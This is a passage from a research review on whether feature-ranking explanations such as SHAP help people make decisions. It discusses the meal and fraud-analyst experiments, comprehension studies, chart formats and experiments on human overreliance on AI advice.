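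In the proxy version, 183 people on Mechanical Turk each saw 24 meals, learned the true fat content, and guessed what the AI would decide. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants guessed its answer correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. They trusted the AI that showed similar photographs more, and 62% said they would rather use it to judge real meals.

Another 102 people then judged the meals themselves. This time the preference was reversed, with 65% putting more trust in the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, participants reached the right answer only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with photographs. The proxy task had shown no difference in performance between the two, and the trust ratings had favored the lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

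The researchers think mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to guess the AI's answer from it, but they can judge a meal by accepting the AI's recommendation. Participants may have found the ingredient lists tiring to check and taken them as a sign that the AI was competent. The experiments did not test this idea directly, though it would apply equally to an official with a full caseload and a list of six features.

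Participants' actual decisions also gave some evidence that explanations help. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. But only 19 people got the recommendation alone, and those who also got an explanation did no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation.

### The fraud analysts

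Experiments with professionals doing their own jobs are rare. Two of them involved the same three fraud analysts at an online retailer. The retailer's model gives every order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see orders that the model doesn't clearly classify as legitimate or fraudulent. Their task is similar to a counsellor's, although they are not public officials. They look at a file, a risk score and, in some conditions, the six features that contributed most to the score.

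*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier experiment. The analysts judged some orders from the order details alone, then others with the model's score added, and finally others with both the score and an explanation. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which all produce feature rankings. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone, 51% with the score added, and between 57% and 60% with an explanation as well, depending on the method. The score seems to have made them hasty, and the explanations seem to have restored some of the lost accuracy.

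In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with new orders and a design closer to the analysts' normal work.

| | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Measure of success | Accuracy and related measures | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
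| Analyst's options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Uninformative explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
| Orders per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with each method | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |

The new measure of success, Percent Dollar Regret, reflects the fact that some mistakes cost more than others. A correctly approved order is worth four times its price to the retailer, once for the sale and three times for the customer's expected later purchases. Blocking a legitimate order loses 0.8 times its price on average. This assumes a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. With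 these values, the formula is

$$\text{PDR}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of legitimate orders blocked}+3\times\text{value of frauds approved}}{4\times\text{value of all legitimate orders}}$$

If 15 of 100 orders of equal value are fraudulent, an analyst who approves eight frauds and blocks ten legitimate orders loses (0.8 × 10 + 3 × 8) ÷ (4 × 85), or 9.4% of the possible revenue. Another who approves four frauds and blocks fourteen legitimate orders loses 6.8%. Both make 18 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same.

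The results for the seven conditions were as follows.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| The same with SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
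| The same with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| The same with random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| The same with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made analysts faster. Most of the time saved came from referring fewer orders to a senior colleague, and the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes. None of the three explanation methods significantly improved revenue or accuracy over the score alone. SHAP added about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter about 14.

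The explanations made analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Revenue loss was also highest with LIME, although not significantly different from the loss in the other conditions.

The irrelevant features included the last digit of the card number. Analysts noticed that something was wrong with the random and irrelevant lists and rated the information they had much lower, even though they could still see the order details and the score. Yet they performed about as well as with the real explanations. If the real rankings had been guiding their decisions, replacing them with useless ones should have changed their performance.

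### Which changes mattered

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so the exact contribution of each change is unknown, although the numbers can narrow the estimates for some.

Showing analysts the score raised their accuracy by almost six percentage points but barely improved revenue, the new measure of success, because the gain came from blocking fewer legitimate orders, the less costly kind of mistake. The new measure does not explain why the benefit of explanations disappeared, since in the later experiment they did not raise accuracy over the score alone either.

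The share of fraudulent orders is a more likely reason. In a longer version of the paper, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) suggest that analysts who expect little fraud will do badly when half the orders are fraudulent. Analysts in the earlier experiment caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud. Accuracy is also a poor guide at the actual fraud rate of 15%, because an analyst who approved every order would catch no fraud but still be right 85% of the time, which is more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions.

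Explanations may also have had little benefit in the earlier study. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy over the score alone was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. The 2024 paper nonetheless describes their result as a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations.

The later experiment also has weaknesses. The conditions came in a fixed sequence, starting with the order details and ending with the uninformative explanations, so the analysts had more practice by the time they saw explanations. Practice should have made them faster. This could have exaggerated the time saved by the score, but it makes the slowdown with SHAP more convincing. The analysts also got no feedback on their mistakes, though they told the interviewers that they do in their normal work. With feedback, they might have learned which features to take seriously.

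The analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features compared with past decisions. They also wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant parts of the file. Because the analysts saw mostly uncertain cases, the result may not hold for agencies that review the people with the highest scores, since the reasons for those predictions may be clearer.

### The comparisons a sound test needs

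To find out whether a feature ranking improves decisions, researchers need four groups of officials, or four sets of comparable cases, assigned at random.

| What officials see | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The case file, with no model | How well officials decide unaided |
| The file and the prediction | What the prediction adds to the file |
| The file, the prediction and the ranking | What the ranking adds to the prediction |
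| The file, the prediction and an uninformative explanation | Whether the ranking's content matters, or only the presence of a list |

Leaving out the prediction-only group can make an explanation look much more useful than it is. In the meal experiment, people given a recommendation with an explanation beat those without the AI by 28 percentage points, but the recommendation alone accounted for 22 of those points. Amarasinghe and colleagues find that this group was missing from a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen from records of past operations. The anaesthetists did better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody saw the model's predictions alone, so the study cannot show whether the explanations helped.

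The uninformative explanation works like a placebo in a drug trial. Any list might make an official slow down and reread the file, which could improve her decisions even if the list were nonsense. An agency that saw this improvement might conclude that its SHAP values were useful when a reminder to check the file would have helped as much.

The job-centre trial made the right comparison for judging what its panel of factors adds to the score. But no group saw an uninformative panel, so any effect could come from the six features listed or simply from having a panel on the screen.

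### Why a few officials are not enough

The three fraud analysts made 500 decisions in each condition, but only about 75 of the 500 orders were fraudulent. The share of fraud they caught fell from 49% with the score alone to 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight orders. That could be chance, or it could be serious harm that the experiment was too small to confirm, so the finding of "no significant difference" is only limited evidence that SHAP had no effect.

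Collecting more decisions from the same three analysts would help only up to a point. One analyst worked much faster than the others. Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts and still found that the score saved time and that SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. The adjustment cannot show how a fourth analyst would have behaved, or whether newcomers use explanations differently from experienced staff. This limitation matters a great deal for an employment service with hundreds of counsellors, but hardly at all for the retailer, which had no other analysts available.

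Testing whether a feature ranking improves decisions can require many officials. Suppose an agency wants to detect an improvement from 70% to 75% correct decisions, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the improvement if it exists. It would need about 1,250 independent decisions with the ranking and as many without. Decisions by the same official are not independent, because some officials are better than others. If these differences account for 5% of the variation, 50 decisions by one official carry about as much information as 14 or 15 independent ones. The agency would then need roughly 86 officials in each group, each making 50 decisions.

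Small usability studies have the same problem. If 16 of 20 participants complete a task, the success rate in the wider population could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. A study of this size can help find a confusing button, but its estimate is too imprecise for deciding whether to give the tool to a whole agency.

Researchers need fewer officials if each one works under every condition, because they can then compare each person's results across conditions. They should vary the order between officials, so that practice does not favour whichever condition comes last. Even then, an official who has learned from the rankings what the model relies on will remember it when she later sees only the score.

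## What non-experts understand from a feature ranking

Researchers often judge whether people understand an explanation by asking them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user evaluations of AI explanations published between 2019 and 2024. SHAP was the most common method, used in 33 of them, and many of the evaluations had participants rate their own understanding. Studies that also test participants show that people can feel they understand a model and still be unable to predict its output.

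### Feeling sure and being right

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". People think they understand how everyday devices and natural phenomena work, but rate their understanding lower once they have to explain them. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion.

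Their participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's predicted risk of default. Red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked features that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger contributions. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could also load more requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction. They therefore had much more information than a counsellor who sees six features of one jobseeker.

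Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part on their own. Most people in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicted. A 4 meant they also knew which features mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

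| Average rating after | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six described a new applicant and asked which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall into, such as 0–20% or 81–100%. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66. Guessing would have produced an average of 1.86.

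People rated their understanding lower after seeing their test results, but not after just taking the test. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers gave lower ratings than they had after exploring the explanations. Writing an explanation had already lowered the moderated group's ratings, but it made no significant difference to the crowd workers. The crowd workers spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten in the moderated group. They were also more confident in their test answers, even though these were further off.

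The drop in ratings may exaggerate the illusion. Anyone told they got two of eight questions right is likely to think less of their understanding. The early ratings were also fairly modest. Someone who chose 4 claimed only to know which features mattered more than others, which isn't enough to predict a new applicant's risk. But the final averages were below 4, so many participants had come to doubt that they knew even that much.

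The scoring was also strict. If the model predicted 69%, answers of 81–100% and 0–20% counted as equally wrong. The moderated group's answers were off by about one range on average, compared with 1.7 ranges for guesses, so the group knew something about the model. They may have learned it from SHAP or already had sensible ideas about who fails to repay a loan. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study cannot separate the two.

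### Decision-makers, students and lawyers

Researchers at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics surveyed ten higher-education decision-makers and 42 students about a model that predicts whether a student will graduate. Its features included school grades, exam scores and the number of years between leaving school and starting university. Respondents saw SHAP plots for individual students and answered test questions about them. Decision-makers answered 95% correctly and students 89%, but with only ten decision-makers, this difference means little.

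These scores are far above the 36% scored by Chromik's moderated group, mainly because the questions were different. The Budapest participants answered questions about a plot of one prediction, while the lenders had to predict the model's output for someone new. A counsellor could do very well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, but she needs the second kind of knowledge to notice when the model's prediction for a jobseeker is odd.

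Participants scored well but still had reservations about how easy the plots were to interpret, the reverse of what happened with the lenders. On a scale from 1 to 5, decision-makers rated the individual plots 3.30 for ease of interpretation, and students rated them 3.67.

Decision-makers also rated the SHAP summary plot, a global plot with a row for each feature and a dot in every row for each student. The dot's colour shows the feature's value, and its position shows the feature's contribution to that student's prediction. Decision-makers found the plot attractive (4.1) but hard to interpret (2.4). One doubted that any teacher or decision-maker would have time to work out such complicated diagrams. Decision-makers much preferred plots of how the predicted chance of graduating changes as two features change, which scored 4.2 for ease of interpretation. The summary plot's low rating matters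 because policymakers are more likely to see global explanations than individual ones, though a rating of difficulty doesn't measure how many people misread the plot.

Legal experts were even less comfortable with SHAP. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine of them to act as a bank's legal adviser and judge explanations for customers whom a model had refused a loan, then held six follow-up interviews. All nine experts saw a global SHAP plot, and eight saw local SHAP plots for individual customers.

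The global plot did little to help participants understand the decision, mainly because it contained nothing about the customer. Most said the local plots helped to some extent but left questions open. Opinions of the local plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative" and "too difficult for me", and two experts thought these plots could mislead people. Several participants would have preferred plain text. Participants were split on whether a customer could use a local plot to contest the refusal, and most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

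State and colleagues did not test comprehension, so nobody knows whether the experts who found the plots useful had read them correctly. Some of the experts who doubted the plots may have understood them best. One suspected that the global plot was misleading because moving money from a savings account to a checking account would not really improve a customer's chance of getting a loan. The objection is sound, since a feature's rank doesn't show what such a transfer would do, but a questionnaire would record it as dissatisfaction with the explanation.

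None of the participants in these three studies were employment counsellors or child-protection workers. The Budapest decision-makers come closest to the officials and policymakers who receive public forecasts, but there were only ten of them.

### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

The same SHAP values can appear in several kinds of chart. For the man over 56 in the worked example, a bar chart would show bars of 0.225 for age and 0.175 for length of unemployment. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end. It starts at the average risk of 0.20, rises to 0.425 after adding age, and reaches the prediction of 0.60 after adding length of unemployment. A force plot puts everything on a single line, with the features that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other.

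Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared the three formats in an experiment with 267 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. The charts explained a model's predictions of Boston house prices from twelve features, including the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each participant saw two of the formats and answered nine questions about each. The questions asked which features mattered most, whether a feature had raised or lowered the predicted price, and what several features added up to. The following estimates of how often a typical participant was right come from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

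| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features count most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of a feature's effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect of several features | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Bar charts and waterfall plots did about equally well. Waterfall plots had no significant advantage when participants saw them first, even though they are meant to make it easier to see that the contributions add up to the prediction. They did slightly better than bar charts when they came second. Force plots did worst when they came first, but most of their disadvantage disappeared when participants had already worked with another format. An official who uses force plots every day might therefore get used to them, but a minister who sees one in a briefing probably won't.

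The type of question mattered more than the choice of chart. With any of the three charts, most people could pick out the most important features, but about half or more made mistakes on any other task. A short feature list can therefore seem clear to everyone in a meeting because they can all read the order.

Two of the four questions about direction asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. SHAP values alone cannot answer this, but 91% of participants said that the price would go up or down. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people used common sense, for example that more crime makes a house cheaper. The low scores for direction therefore don't mean that half the participants confused positive and negative bars. One question about combined effects was also unusually hard. It asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a certain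 value, and 52% of participants would have been right if any set that did so had counted.

The researchers then redesigned the waterfall plot to run from top to bottom, and the force plot so that features that raised the price appeared on the right, as in the other charts. Another 279 people tried the new versions and did no better overall. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and work as well as the alternatives.

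Participants in the Budapest survey also found bars easier than force plots, and decision-makers felt this more strongly than students. But several people complained that the bar chart left out the predicted chance of graduating, which the force plot included. An agency that uses bars should at least print the prediction beside them. Otherwise, an official can see that low maths marks counted most against a student, but not whether the student is at risk.

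### Does knowing more about AI help?

In the house-price experiments, people who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. Experience with reading charts made no clear difference. Participants rated themselves on both, so some who said they knew more about AI may not have known much.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used an objective test of AI literacy to sort data scientists into novices and experts, then moved the few people whose interviews contradicted their scores. This left 11 novices and 12 experts. In an earlier round of recruitment, they had tried a self-rating questionnaire, but dropped it because almost everybody rated themselves highly. The participants explored a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic, with a SHAP tutorial, several kinds of SHAP plot and the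 option to write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question and could easily be chance with so few people. Both groups were confident in their answers, with averages of 5.95 and 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The two groups made different mistakes. Novices studied every plot and went back to check details, which probably helped them in the test, but they tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data. Some used it to make up stories about the passengers. One supposed that those with expensive tickets survived because they had more lifeboats. Experts started from their own ideas about the data, skimmed the plots and often ignored them. Several blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these. One expert couldn't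 tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope (the change in the prediction when the feature increases by one unit), which it is not.

The novices' test scores probably overstate how well officials would do, because most participants had a master's degree and the novices rated their knowledge of machine learning at 4.5 out of 7. The novices' habits may be more relevant to officials than their scores. An experienced counsellor knows a lot about jobseekers but little about models, so she could behave like either group. She might trust the list because she cannot check it, or disregard it because she already has her own view of the jobseeker.

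### Where the mistakes come from

An agency can use a better chart or clearer labels to correct some of the mistakes people made in these studies. Other mistakes arise because people want information that SHAP values don't contain.

People misread the sign or size of a contribution mostly because of how it is displayed. In the Budapest plots, red marked features that raised the chance of graduating, which confused several people because they associate red with something bad. The loan table also used red for features that raised the prediction, but the colour fitted because the prediction was a risk. The standard colours of SHAP charts can therefore help readers of an unemployment forecast but confuse readers of an employment forecast. Readers also make mistakes that no colour scheme would prevent. A novice in the Titanic study remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive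 than women, when it showed the opposite, and then used that memory to judge another prediction.

A policymaker who sees age at the top of a global ranking based on mean absolute values cannot tell whether being older raises or lowers the forecast, because the method removes the signs.

Generalising from one case can mislead because the method gives the same feature different contributions for different people. Suppose a second man over 56 has only just lost his job. In the worked example, the average risk was 0.20 and age alone raised it to 0.35. If this man's risk is 0.18 based on length of unemployment alone and 0.36 based on both features, age contributes 0.165. A counsellor who correctly read age's contribution as 0.225 on the first man's list would be wrong to apply that figure to the second man.

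Chromik and colleagues observed how people make this mistake by having six participants think aloud. After a few requests, one decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found a case that didn't fit. Others remembered striking cases as rules. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, overlooking that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Some assumed that a feature must always affect the prediction in the same direction, so that two dependants would have the same effect as one, only stronger. When the model's predictions didn't fit this assumption, they called the model illogical.

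All six participants realised that features interact, but they often misjudged how much, even though the table let them compare 16 cases at once and load more. Seeing many cases did give them a chance to notice exceptions, which someone with a single list does not have.

The method also leads people to treat contributions as causes. They may think a contribution shows how the prediction would change if the feature changed, as 91% of participants did in the house-price experiment. They may also think it shows what would happen to the person if the feature changed. One Budapest student wrote that the bar chart was the right one for seeing what a student needs to improve. The researchers themselves suggested that a tutor could recommend extra maths to a student whose maths score had lowered the prediction. That may be good advice, but it needs evidence that extra maths teaching helps such students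 to graduate.

In the same model, history exam scores between 80 and 100 raised the predicted chance of graduating, while lower and higher scores reduced it. Two students with 60 and 110 points could both see history listed as a negative factor, although a higher score would tend to improve the first student's prediction and a lower score the second's. The list would not show this difference. The researchers think that scores above 100 lower the prediction because these students took the advanced exam in history and therefore usually not in maths. If so, doing worse in history would not itself help the second student graduate.

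A chart can make the causal reading more tempting, for instance by showing features as pushing a prediction up or down. But the house-price participants made the same mistake with plain bars, so a plainer chart is not enough to prevent it.

When readers don't know what a feature means, the fault is in the labels and in how the analysts prepared the data. Some of the Budapest plots cut off long feature names, and one student could not tell what a bar stood for. Full names are not always enough. The graduation model recorded a student's field with two yes-or-no features, one for engineering and technology and one for natural sciences. Students of economics or social sciences had "no" for both. Someone reading such a student's plot would find two fields the student doesn't study among the factors behind the prediction, and would have to know the coding to understand that two "no" values mean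 economics or social sciences.

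## Experiments on trust, reliance and accuracy

A misread feature ranking does harm only if it changes someone's decision. Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's output, and overreliance is following that output when it is wrong. Experiments can measure both, but most have used students and crowd workers instead of officials.

### How to measure overreliance

To judge whether people should have agreed with a model, researchers need to know which of its predictions were right and record people's decisions separately for the right and wrong ones. The overall rate of agreement is not enough, because it combines agreement with right and wrong predictions.

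Suppose a counsellor labels 100 jobseekers as likely or unlikely to become long-term unemployed. The model is right about 70 of them. She then labels another 100, this time with a feature ranking as well. The model is again right about 70.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model when it is right (70 cases) | 56 | 63 |
| Follows the model when it is wrong (30 cases) | 12 | 19 |
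| Agrees with the model | 68 | 82 |
| Makes the correct decision | 74 | 74 |

There are only two labels, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong prediction. She therefore makes 56 + 18 = 74 correct decisions without the ranking and 63 + 11 = 74 with it. The ranking leads her to agree with the model in 14 more cases but doesn't change her accuracy. An agency that recorded only agreement might well conclude that the ranking was a success.

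In general, for a choice between two answers,

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

where p is the share of predictions that are right, a is the share of right predictions the person follows, and b is the share of wrong predictions she follows. The difference between a and b shows how well she tells good advice from bad. In the example it falls from 40 percentage points to 27.

The formula also shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot a mistake. If it makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow every prediction, right or wrong, their accuracy changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points. They gain 7.4 points with a model that is right 87% of the time and nothing with one that is right half the time. Such gains come from persuading people to follow the model more often, and people would gain even more by accepting every prediction without looking at the explanation.

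Agreement is also a weak measure because the counsellor might have chosen the same label unaided. Researchers can get round this by asking for a decision both before and after they show the model's output. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, with 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. Participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the AI contradicted it.

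Asking participants for a first answer may make them look more independent than they would be at work. Those who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it.

### The experiments of 2019 to 2021

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy tested SHAP on 159 people, mostly students with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning. Participants had to decide whether a model's alerts were correct, much as an inspector has to decide which lead warnings to believe.

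In the first of two experiments, 102 undergraduates judged whether alerts that a person earned more than $50,000 a year were correct. They first saw five features and the model's confidence score, then judged the same case again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% with them. The difference was not significant, and a further test indicated that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. This is better evidence than most null results, because it makes a large benefit on that task unlikely. The students also reported almost the same mental effort with SHAP as without it.

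The second experiment used thirteen features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. The 57 participants did not do significantly better with SHAP, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial gain or loss. SHAP did change what they thought about. For one pupil whose absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the value mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see it.

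The students in the first experiment also described how they could have told correct alerts from false ones, citing feature values most often and the confidence score next. Some used SHAP to adjust that score, for example by trusting a low score less when a counter-intuitive feature had pulled it down. Weerts and colleagues worry about the prominence of the confidence score because such scores are often poorly calibrated, meaning that cases with a score of 0.8 may turn out positive much more or less than 80% of the time. Officials who use feature rankings to adjust confidence scores could therefore be starting from a misleading number.

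Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, added a placebo. They showed 796 crowd workers pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both predicted New York prices, so the New York model was always the right choice. The task is closer to a policymaker's decision about which model to adopt than to a counsellor's decision about a jobseeker.

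Every participant saw bar charts of feature importance. Some saw SHAP values, others saw weights from a linear regression (ridge or lasso), and the rest saw random numbers. The researchers also varied the data, using a dense version and a sparse version with eight more features, six of them categories coded as yes or no.

| What the bars showed | Right choices, dense data | Right choices, sparse data |
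|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw a placebo of random, uninformative bars with sparse data still chose correctly 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which gave the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones. On sparse data, SHAP seems to have helped by almost 20 percentage points compared with guessing, but by only about nine compared with the placebo. On dense data, its advantage over the placebo was only three points. People shown ridge weights with sparse data did worse than those shown random bars. The number of features in the chart, from one to nineteen, made no detectable difference.

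The large difference between the two versions of the data is a reason not to generalise from a single success with SHAP. The later experiment with fraud analysts also included uninformative explanations, and the real rankings had no clear advantage over them.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied how people respond to wrong advice from an AI. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so that blindly agreeing with it was a poor strategy and people and the AI could correct each other's mistakes.

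People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition. But explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out, as in the counsellor's example. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction, the text equivalent of a feature ranking.

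In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. This reduced overreliance, probably because people stopped overlooking the negative ending of a review that began with praise. But overall accuracy was lower than with highlights only for the predicted answer.

All these results date from before 2022, and later findings differ slightly. The largest pooled analysis, from 2026, found a small average gain from explanations, whereas most of the early experiments found none. Newer studies also found a tendency to accept wrong advice, though it varies with the reader and the form of the explanation.

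### Where explanations raised accuracy

Bansal and colleagues collected results from some early experiments in which people who had an AI and its explanations did clearly better than people working alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, one experiment | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another experiment | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
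| Judging whether a person's income is high | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, the AI did better alone than people did with its help. People who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one will improve if they follow a model that is right 87% of the time, whatever makes them follow it. Such a result is of little use to an agency that keeps officials in charge because they know things the model doesn't, since it doesn't show that people corrected any of the model's mistakes.

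Two of these experiments reported a gain over the prediction alone, which is a more demanding comparison. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, identify them as the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues and a study of fake hotel reviews by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan. In both, participants chose between two answers about a photograph or a piece of text. The experiments that found no gain used facts about defendants, borrowers, houses or incomes, and in some of them participants gave a number instead of making a choice.

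Alufaisan and colleagues asked 300 people to predict either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or whether a person had a high income. A third of the participants worked unaided, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and an explanation of it. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

For incomes, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, people did significantly better with the AI than without it. For defendants, where it was right about 69% of the time, the AI's prediction made no significant difference. Adding an explanation made no significant difference in either task, even though people had only a simple choice to make.

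This experiment did not test feature rankings directly, because its explanations were short rules stating which facts were enough to determine the prediction. Still, the contrast with the hotel reviews suggests that some explanations help because people can check them. Someone reading a review can judge whether a highlighted phrase sounds fake, but a counsellor who sees "over 56" on a list already knows the man's age and cannot check whether the model has given it the right weight.

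### The bail experiment

Courts in about a third of American counties use computer risk assessments to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, used this decision to compare SHAP with counterfactual explanations. They recruited 738 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 559 who passed the attention checks and gave complete answers.

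Each participant read the profiles of 30 real defendants and rated, from 0 to 10, the risk that each would commit another crime before trial. The profiles came from data that the news organisation ProPublica had published for its investigation of COMPAS. The researchers trained their own model on six features covering age, criminal history and the current charge. They left out race and sex, as is normal for real risk tools, but participants saw both. The model would score a defendant who reoffended higher than one who did not about 68% of the time.

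The researchers assigned participants to six groups. One saw only the profile, and another also saw the model's risk score. Two groups saw the score with SHAP explanations. One of them saw the full lists of features that raised and lowered the risk, and the other saw only the top feature from each list. The last two groups saw the score with three altered profiles that would have switched the prediction between high and low risk. Any feature could change in the "diverse" version, but only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change in the "selective" version.

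The researchers scored each rating's accuracy as 1 − (f − o)², where f is the predicted risk from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. A participant who puts the risk at 0.7 scores 0.91 if the defendant reoffends and 0.51 if he doesn't. The model averaged 0.80, and people who saw only the profile averaged about 0.71. The table shows how much of that gap each kind of help closed, and whether participants' opinions of the model matched its accuracy and fairness in the cases they saw.

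| What participants saw with the profile | Accuracy score | Share of gap closed | Judged the model's accuracy well | Judged its fairness well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% | No | No |
| Score and full SHAP lists | 0.76 | 54% | No | Yes |
| Score and top SHAP features | 0.75 | 47% | No | No |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% | Yes | No |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 38% | No | No |

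All five groups did better than people who saw only the profile, but worse than the model. None of the explanations produced a significant improvement over the score alone. The four groups that saw explanations closed slightly less of the gap between the profile-only group and the model than the group that saw just the score. Complete explanations did somewhat better than shortened ones, which suggests that agencies showing only the top few features may be using the less helpful version.

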